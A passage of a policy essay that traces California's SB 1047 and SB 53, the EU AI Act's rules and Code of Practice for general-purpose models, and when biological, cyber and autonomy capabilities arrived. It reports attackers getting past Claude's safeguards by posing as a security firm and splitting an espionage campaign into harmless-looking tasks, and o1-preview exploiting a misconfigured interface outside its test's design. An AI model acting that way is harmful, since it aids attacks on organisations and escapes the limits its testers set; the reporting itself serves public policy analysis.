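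Lofgren's complaint about the tests was harder to answer. Wiener pointed to draft guidance that NIST had issued in July 2024, and to safety commitments the largest developers had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. If legislators waited for completely clear standards, he wrote, "the result will be to never enact any legislation at all". The final bill required developers to "consider" federal guidance and industry practice, a weaker duty than the one Lofgren had criticized, which was to "adhere" to guidance. But a company would still have had to guess what a court would regard as reasonable care while the science was new, and in that sense the bill would have been early even if the danger was close.

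Legislators amended the bill after the eight members wrote to Newsom. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo welcomed the changes but still saw a "lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law at this time" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Such controls would help whether or not a model was involved, but would not address cyberattacks.

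### Did the bill measure the wrong thing?

Newsom's main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large model.

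The point about smaller models has some merit. The Assembly committee had warned that a model trained with only 10^25 operations might one day be capable of a critical harm. The state could have lowered the compute threshold, but the $100 million condition would have kept cheaper models exempt until the legislature changed the statute. But this is a reason to add small models to the law, and the veto left large models uncovered too.

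Newsom's point about high-risk settings applies better to AI risks that depend on where a model is used, such as diagnostic errors in a hospital. A model that can coach someone through making a pathogen is dangerous wherever that person can access it.

Fine-tuning exposed another weakness in measuring compute. The committee's analysis made a rough comparison. A leaked specification suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), while OpenAI's guidance indicated that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, or one part in 65 million, could start to change a model's behavior. A user could therefore alter a safe model long before reaching the 3 × 10^25 operations at which the bill would treat it as a new one. The final text required the original developer's tests to account for such changes, but nobody knew how well a developer could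 predict them.

Other critics would have objected in any year, because they wanted the law to deal with users and not developers. An industry coalition complained in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Mark Surman, president of the open-source software developer Mozilla, worried that a developer who had tested a model properly could still be liable after someone else modified it.

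### Did it belong in Congress?

OpenAI opposed the bill but did not argue that the danger was distant. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the aim of ensuring that companies develop and deploy frontier systems safely. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks were a national security matter, that federal agencies had the expertise to manage them, and that states competing for the same few specialists would dilute that expertise. It also argued that separate state laws would create a patchwork, slow innovation and encourage engineers and companies to leave California. Kwon cited Biden's executive order and several bills in Congress as evidence of federal progress.

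Wiener said OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He had already answered the claim that companies would leave California by pointing out that the bill applied to any covered developer doing business there, even one with its head office in another state. He had also told Lofgren that, apart from its TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data".

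Newsom agreed with Wiener on this point, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Lofgren praised the veto in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) and said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance".

The case for federal rules is good, because pathogens and cyberattacks cross state borders and the relevant intelligence is in Washington. But it was a reason to reject a state law in 2024 only if federal action followed. Five months after Kwon's letter, President Trump revoked the executive order Kwon had cited. The bill did allow for federal rules to take over, since it would not have applied wherever federal law preempted it.

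### The veto and the working group

Newsom thought the bill was premature because the state knew too little, not because the danger was far off. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", he wrote, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he first wanted "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of what models could do and how fast they were improving.

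Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he summed up Newsom's position as "the risks are urgent but we must move with caution". He also said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to change the bill. His complaint seems fair, because the bill had been public for more than seven months and Newsom commissioned the missing study only on the day of the veto. The state could also have enacted the bill and used a study to inform the threshold updates planned for 2027. But Newsom would then have imposed legal duties for two years based on a threshold he already thought was wrong.

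The veto led directly to the study. Newsom asked three academics to help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to the Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom also told the state's emergency services office, which was already examining AI risks to the energy supply, to examine risks to water systems over the following year and to communications soon after.

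Li, Cuéllar and Chayes became co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which could recommend rules but not impose them. In December 2024, their *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* promised a draft report in the first quarter of 2025, followed by public comments and a final report by the summer. Even the draft was therefore due after SB 1047's first duties would have begun. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener used its recommendations for SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 took effect exactly one year after SB 1047 would have.

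## April 2021 to August 2025: the EU's rules for general-purpose models

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, the EU's AI Act had been in force for almost two months. Under its chapter on general-purpose models, developers must do some of the same things the California bill would have required, including testing for catastrophic risks, protecting models against theft and reporting incidents. However, the European Commission had drafted the Act for other purposes, and legislators added the chapter while negotiating the rest. Frontier developers had no duties under the Act until more than four years after the Commission proposed it, and the Commission could not enforce those duties for another year.

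### A proposal built around uses

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 would have regulated AI systems by their intended use, banning a few uses and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as predicting whether someone will reoffend. A model that can draft a contract, debug software and explain virology has no single intended use, and the proposal had no category for it. *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) says the Commission dealt only with systems designed for specific purposes and did not anticipate models like ChatGPT and GPT-4.

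General-purpose models already existed, though. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in June 2020. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) attributes their omission to the public not yet being widely aware of them. By August 2021, some people were already calling for the Act to cover them.

The Council took up the problem first. Its presidency passes to a different country every six months, and three presidencies in a row rewrote the text:

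- Slovenia, in the second half of 2021, added an article that mostly exempted general-purpose AI. Duties would arise only when someone sold or used it for a purpose that the Act already covered.
- France, in the first half of 2022, proposed certain duties for general-purpose AI that people might use as a high-risk system or as part of one.
- Czechia, in the second half of 2022, proposed that such AI should meet all the requirements for high-risk systems.

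The Council adopted its common position on 6 December 2022. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* reports that it left the Commission to define the obligations in later implementing acts. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, so it cannot have prompted any of these changes. GPT-3 and its early rivals are the more likely cause. All three texts still tied the duties to particular uses, which is a poor way to regulate a model that could help someone build a weapon.

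ChatGPT had a much clearer effect on the European Parliament. It reached 100 million users in two months, and OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. That June, Parliament adopted a position that set requirements for every "foundation model", whatever its use. The law firm CMS explains that after the success of these tools, regulating AI only by its intended use seemed insufficient.

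### The dispute of November 2023

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text. On 24 October 2023 their negotiators seemed close to a tiered system, with light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. But the Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself. The Council's plan would have given the Commission until February 2026, six months after the duties eventually began.

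The plan nearly collapsed on 9 November, when several governments objected to any rules for foundation models at a meeting of a Council technical committee. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. France, Germany and Italy now wanted companies to regulate themselves under a code of conduct. France called this "regulated self-regulation", according to Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue*.

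Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for the change. They feared that binding rules would disadvantage them against American and Chinese competitors, which already had far more computing power, money and staff. This was a reasonable objection to Parliament's original plan, which covered every foundation model. It was weaker against the tiered system, because the strictest duties would have applied mainly to the leading developers, most of which were outside Europe.

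On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise. It kept the tiers, replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", and proposed to identify models with systemic risk initially by the computing power used to train them. It also provided for voluntary codes of practice and did not mention penalties. In December the negotiators reached a deal that kept most of this structure but gave the Commission powers to enforce it. The code that France, Germany and Italy had wanted in place of binding duties became one way of complying with them.

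### What developers have to do

Developers of general-purpose models have four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. They must tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model openly, including its weights, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

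The duties aimed at the three dangers are in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online edition of the text, and apply only to models with systemic risk. Their developers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-team tests;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise from developing, releasing or using it;
- document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"; and
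- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

Unlike SB 1047, Article 55 does not expressly ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it does not require a shutdown capability. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it has had this power only since August 2026. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research before release, an exemption that caused difficulty in July 2026.

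The legal test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training passes the threshold of 10^25 operations, though the developer can try to rebut this. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model.

European legislators, unlike California's, set this threshold below the training compute of models already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-4, which was probably trained with about twice the threshold amount of compute, fifteen months before the Act was signed.

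The lower threshold let the EU's rules apply before developers built larger models, but it also brought in models that were probably not very dangerous. California's legislative analysts thought it unlikely that a model of GPT-4's generation could cause a catastrophe. Covering such models seems acceptable when the duty is to test and report, because a developer can only show that a model is harmless by testing it.

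### The year between duty and enforcement

The calendar for general-purpose models has five dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline for the code of practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply |

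The one-year gap between duty and enforcement came at least as much from starting the duties early as from delaying enforcement. Legislators chose 2 August 2026 as the default date for the whole Act and then moved some parts forward. They cited "the rapid pace of technological advancements" as the reason for advancing the duties on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Recital 179*. They left the Commission's powers to investigate these developers on the default date. They also excluded Article 101, which contains the fines, from the early start, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows.

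Legislators never directly explained why they delayed the fines. The closest they came was saying, in the same recital, that the infrastructure for governing the Act should be working before August 2026. Presumably they thought the Commission needed time to hire staff and developers needed time to learn what the duties meant in practice. Both reasons are sensible, but they are in tension with the claim that the technology was moving too fast to wait.

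Older models have even longer to comply. Grok-3, released in February 2025, has until August 2027. Most models of that age will have few users by then, so the delay may not matter much. It matters more for models whose weights people have already downloaded, and it gives developers a reason to argue that an updated model still counts as the old one. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to document which of their models qualify for the later date.

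### Writing the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers to do state-of-the-art testing and mitigate risks, but it does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was supposed to supply those details before the duties began.

The European Commission launched the process in July 2024. Its AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and more than 1,400 people from companies, universities, campaign groups, copyright holders and national governments took part. The first full meeting was on 30 September 2024, according to the law firm Freshfields. One working group dealt with transparency and copyright, and three dealt with safety and security. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and revised the text after each round of comments. They received more than 1,600 written submissions and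 held 40 workshops.

The code of practice was due on 2 May 2025, which left only seven months after the first meeting for extensive consultation. The final version appeared on 10 July, 69 days late and 23 days before the duties began. On 18 July the Commission published guidelines on which models and companies the rules covered, according to ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act*.

Missing the deadline had no automatic consequence. Article 56 allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if there was still no adequate code by 2 August (ai-act-law.eu). It did not need to, because on 1 August, one day before the duties began, it confirmed the code as an official way to comply (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

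### What the safety chapter asks for

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

According to CSET, the safety chapter sets out a cycle in which a developer identifies the systemic risks its model could pose, estimates how likely and severe each one is, and decides whether the level of risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process until every risk is acceptable. The developer must always consider the three dangers and harmful manipulation, and look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The chapter also covers safety frameworks (written policies on how the company manages these risks), security measures and incident reporting, according to the Future of Life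 Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The drafters changed which risks companies had to address. Early drafts also listed infringements of fundamental rights among the systemic risks, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*. The final list is closer to the dangers named in Biden's order and SB 1047.

The cycle depends heavily on what level of risk counts as "acceptable", which the developer initially decides, much as it would have judged "unreasonable risk" under SB 1047. An outside authority can question that decision afterwards, but for the first year the Commission had no power to demand the evidence behind it.

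### Who signed and who refused

Some 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the European Commission's AI code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, less than two years after helping to turn their governments against binding rules.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the code of practice, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the code. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are also not on the list of signatories in the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

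The duties are mandatory even though signing the code is voluntary, so Meta, which did not sign, has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information and will have to supply more detail. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

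The Commission promised signatories leniency in the first year. If they did not carry out every commitment immediately, it would assume good faith and help them comply rather than accuse them of breaking the law. But the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act.

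### The 2025 call for a pause

In the summer of 2025 about fifty companies in the EU AI Champions Initiative, an industry group, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act. They had a reasonable argument for general-purpose models. At the start of July the duties were a month away, the code was two months overdue, and the Commission had not yet published its guidelines. Companies could not tell from Article 55 what testing the Commission would accept as adequate. On 3 July Claims Journal (2025) reported that the board of national representatives advising the Commission was considering the end of 2025 for putting the code into practice. On that timetable, the duties would have been binding for about five months before the code took effect.

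Opponents thought the companies were using the delay as an excuse. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, summed up the industry's strategy as "Delay. Pause. Deregulate."

The Commission refused to move the date. A spokesperson said its commitment to the Act's goals "remains unchanged", and the code came out a week later. After that, the case for a pause was much weaker. The Act had been in force for almost a year, and the largest developers had been able to read three public drafts of the code, so little in the final version should have surprised them. They also faced no fines until August 2026. The good-faith promise gave any company that signed much of what a one-year pause would have, except that the duties were still law and the AI Office could start asking how companies were meeting them.

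Smaller developers had a stronger complaint, because 23 days was little time to read the code, decide whether to sign it and change internal procedures. But the safety chapter applied to few of them. The industry campaign had more success with the rules for high-risk systems, which legislators postponed in 2026 because the technical standards were late. Legislators did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

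### Staffing the AI Office

The Commission established the AI Office, one of its own departments, by a decision in January 2024. *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* (Kroet, 2024) reported that the office was a reorganization of an existing unit and would take its new form on 16 June. The Commission planned for 140 staff, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit. Not all 140 would work on regulation, since the office also promotes research, robotics and the use of AI in European industry.

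Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, complained in December 2024 that the AI Office was "massively understaffed". In *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), he counted around 30 people working specifically on the Act, though the Commission had promised 80 extra staff for it a year earlier. He wanted more than 200 people in the two units responsible for compliance and safety by the end of 2025.

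Hiring remained slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in the autumn of 2025, after the duties had begun, that the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. The office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn seven figures. It could hire only EU citizens, and recruitment took so many months that some candidates accepted other jobs. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had no comparable law to enforce, had about 250 staff by then. It could pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality.

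The office grew. *The European AI Office*, on data.europa.eu, gave a staff total for the office's first anniversary, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave another in a reply to Parliament. Pisonero Hernández reported her figure in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

| Date | Total staff | Staff on the Act or on safety | Source |
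|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 60, with 140 planned | Not given | Kroet |
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the Act | Voss |
| June 2025 | More than 100 | Not given | data.europa.eu |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not given | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 145 | 34 in compliance, 38 in safety | Soares |

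The office took about two years to reach the size the Commission had announced in May 2024. In 2025 it planned to hire another 35 people by the end of the year, for a total of about 160, but it still had fewer than that in July 2026. The compliance and safety units together had 72 people, just over a third of the number Voss wanted.

These figures look less alarming given that only a few developers build models with systemic risk, so 38 safety staff can give each of them a fair amount of attention. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, was more concerned. She told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, and that with so few resources the office should concentrate on those few developers. But the 2026 amendments also gave the office more AI systems to supervise, including many that developers build on their own general-purpose models. Legislators told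 the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for 2027, subject to the EU budget, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes the jobs it has advertised as contract positions.

Outside expertise also arrived late. The Act provides for a scientific panel that can formally alert the office to systemic risks. The panel's legal start date was 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still accepting applications the following month, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Its 60 members first met shortly before enforcement began in August 2026. By then the office also had a chief scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford.

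During its year without powers, the office received information from developers and discussed with them how they were assessing and reducing risks, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues.

The European Commission adopted the procedures for using its new powers on 20 July 2026, 13 days before those powers began. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it require access to a model's weights and source code, and tell the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. A company accused of breaking the rules gets at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

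### From proposal to enforcement

The first duties on frontier developers took effect 51 months after the Commission's proposal, and enforcement began 63 months after it. These intervals are accurate for the Act but misleading for its rules on general-purpose models, which were not in the proposal. The table shows the intervals from some other starting points, rounded to the nearest month.

| Starting point | Months to application | Months to enforcement |
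|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 21 April 2021 | 51 | 63 |
| Release of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 32 | 44 |
| Parliament's position on foundation models, 14 June 2023 | 26 | 38 |
| Commission's compromise with a compute test, 19 November 2023 | 20 | 32 |
| Signature of the Act, 13 June 2024 | 14 | 26 |

The fairest starting point for the systemic-risk rules is the compromise of November 2023, the first text that resembled them. The EU's duties on developers took effect 20 months after the compromise, and enforcement began 32 months after it. California took about 12 months for SB 53, a much shorter law for a single state, and could enforce it from the day it applied.

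Without the 2021 proposal, the EU would probably have taken even longer. When ChatGPT appeared, Parliament and the Council were already working on a bill, so they could add a chapter on general-purpose models to it, and they agreed on that chapter about a year later. If the Commission had needed to start with a new proposal in 2023, and it had taken as long as the original Act, it would have become law in 2026.

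## When the targeted capabilities arrived, 2023 to 2026

The EU's duties on model developers began on 2 August 2025, sixteen days after OpenAI first treated one of its models as potentially able to help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI could no longer be confident that the model lacked this ability, but it had not shown that the model had it, so the date of its decision may not mark when the capability arrived. Dates for cyberattacks and loss of control are also uncertain, because they differ depending on whether they are based on reports from companies, reports from testers or real events.

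### Biology: a forecast with a date

On 25 July 2023, three months before Biden signed his order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI and biological weapons. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes six months of work with biosecurity experts on the steps in making a biological weapon that people can't learn from Google or a textbook. Models at the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models without safeguards would fill in all of them.

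Amodei based the extrapolation on trends in computing. He said that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these figures imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 400 times over two years. They don't show how much that growth would improve a model's skill at biology. Amodei offered senators details of the biological tests only in private.

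Still, this was a forecast that people could check later. It named an ability and gave a window, from July 2025 to July 2026.

### What the biology ratings meant

OpenAI rated its models for dangerous abilities on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. Under its policy, it could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was Medium or below (OpenAI, 2024). On 12 September 2024 it released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, with a Medium rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

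According to The Decoder, OpenAI had found that o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered this a limited danger because such experts already know a lot, and it concluded that non-experts could not use the models to create a threat. But OpenAI was still developing a hands-on laboratory test when it released o1-preview. The conclusion about non-experts had the least evidence behind it, yet it allowed the release, since a High rating would have delayed the launch until the company added safeguards. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 seventeen days after the release.

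Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. The third level, ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic activated it on 22 May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, adding stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and filters that block answers on a narrow range of weapons topics. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

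Some of the evidence came from a small trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent. Both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points. The result is a reason for caution, but the trial did not require participants to make anything in a laboratory.

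OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. OpenAI treated it as High for biology, which under its revised policy meant that it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The company described the rating as a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could provide such help.

A developer usually starts with quick tests, such as written questions about laboratory problems. If a model does badly on them, the developer has some reason to think it is safe. If it does well, the remaining way to settle the question is to watch novices work in a laboratory for weeks. A developer's statement that it "could not rule out" a dangerous ability therefore shows when the quick tests stopped providing evidence of safety, but the ability itself may have arrived then or a year later.

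Amodei's forecast looks very accurate on timing, since Anthropic acted two months before his window opened and OpenAI eight days before. But he had predicted a substantial risk that models would supply every missing step, and both companies declared only that they were uncertain about a lower level of help. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so OpenAI's rating is the more useful confirmation.

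### Do models help novices in the laboratory?

That same summer, the research group Active Site ran an experiment that could give a firmer answer than "could not rule out." It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

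Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without them. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

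That range includes a small hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the complete sequence. The trial showed that the models of mid-2025 had not turned most novices into competent virologists, but it did not show that the models were harmless.

Models help novices much more with on-screen work than with hands-on work. In a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, published in early 2026, novices with models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity-related problems as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. Hands-on skill seems to have been the main remaining obstacle in 2025, as OpenAI had supposed but not tested in 2024.

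A year after the release of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still said the company was "treating" its new models as High for biological and chemical risk. No publicly known biological attack has depended on an AI model. Biology therefore has a forecast date of July 2023, declaration dates of May and July 2025, and no incident date.

### Cyberattacks: the incidents came before the high ratings

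Amodei also named cybersecurity in his testimony, though less confidently. Anthropic had studied biology in depth and only suspected that similar misuse was possible in other fields. OpenAI rated o1-preview Low for cyberattack risk in September 2024 and gave o3-mini the same rating in January 2025.

A hacking exercise for o1-preview had already produced an odd result. The target failed to start because of a fault in the test setup. The model found a misconfigured control interface, used it to start a new copy of the target, and made that copy print the answer. The trick was fairly simple, but nobody had designed the exercise to allow it.

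In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand payment. The criminal chose the victims and used the model for much of the technical work. This use arguably meets the wording of Biden's order, but Trump had revoked it seven months earlier.

Anthropic disclosed a more serious case on 13 November 2025. It had detected the attack in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. They got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a legitimate security company and splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless.

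Human operators chose the targets. Claude searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at about four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

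Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces they needed to confirm its account, and the 80 to 90 percent figure is the company's own. Even so, this is the best incident date for AI-run hacking. It is more doubtful for SB 53, because four to six human decisions may well count as meaningful oversight. California's legislature passed the bill in the month Anthropic detected the operation, two months before the public learned of it.

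OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, about five months after Anthropic had detected the espionage. The companies had declared a danger in biology before anyone had seen it in an attack, but in cybersecurity attackers were already using models rated below High. They made up for the models' unreliability by supervising them and trying again. Models will therefore tend to reach a threshold based on what they can do alone after people have already used them to cause damage.

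### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organizations, mainly so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The company said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

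After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write code that exploits it. Anthropic tested its models' ability to do this with flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

The UK's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview, which succeeded on 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also had the model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so the results are better evidence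 of what the model could do to a poorly protected organization than to a well-protected one.

The arrival of Mythos marks a large change in AI capabilities, but not the start of public access to them, because most people could not use the model.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that preliminary tests of Astra, its next major model, meant it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical, OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity. A model reaches Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI added that Astra had played no part in that summer's breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Within weeks, OpenAI gave Astra a firm rating.

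On 3 September the company released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated, without the earlier uncertainty, that the model met the Critical threshold when given the right tools and access. OpenAI had planned to offer the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a limited group of testers first, so the version most customers received was less useful to an attacker than the one it had rated.

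The test results were less uniform than the rating suggests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on a benchmark for writing exploits, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Models may have read about old flaws during training, so the lower score is a better guide to how well Astra can exploit new ones. That success rate could still be enough for an attacker, who can run the model many times and needs to succeed only once.

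OpenAI's cyber ratings rose from Low to Critical in about 19 months. The company rewrote its policy midway through, so the levels are not strictly comparable, but different definitions could not plausibly explain most of the rise.

### Autonomy: from five minutes to seventeen hours

The third danger the laws target, loss of human control, is the hardest to assign a date. In his testimony, Amodei classed it as "long-term" without giving a year. To escape human control, a model would need the ability to work for a long time without help, a tendency to do things its developer did not want, and an opportunity to do them. METR's time horizon measures only the first of these.

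METR uses more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result a computer can check. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and staff check its runs for cheating.

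GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about five minutes on the first version of the test. The time horizon was about 22 minutes for o1-preview and about 39 minutes for the full version of o1, released in December 2024. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's scores for the summer of 2025 as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

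Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took the figures for later models from METR's data file, which uses a larger set of tasks. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Length completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
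| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. On METR's current fit, the doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, time horizons grow about sevenfold in a year (five to eleven times across the interval), compared with a little more than threefold when they double every seven months.

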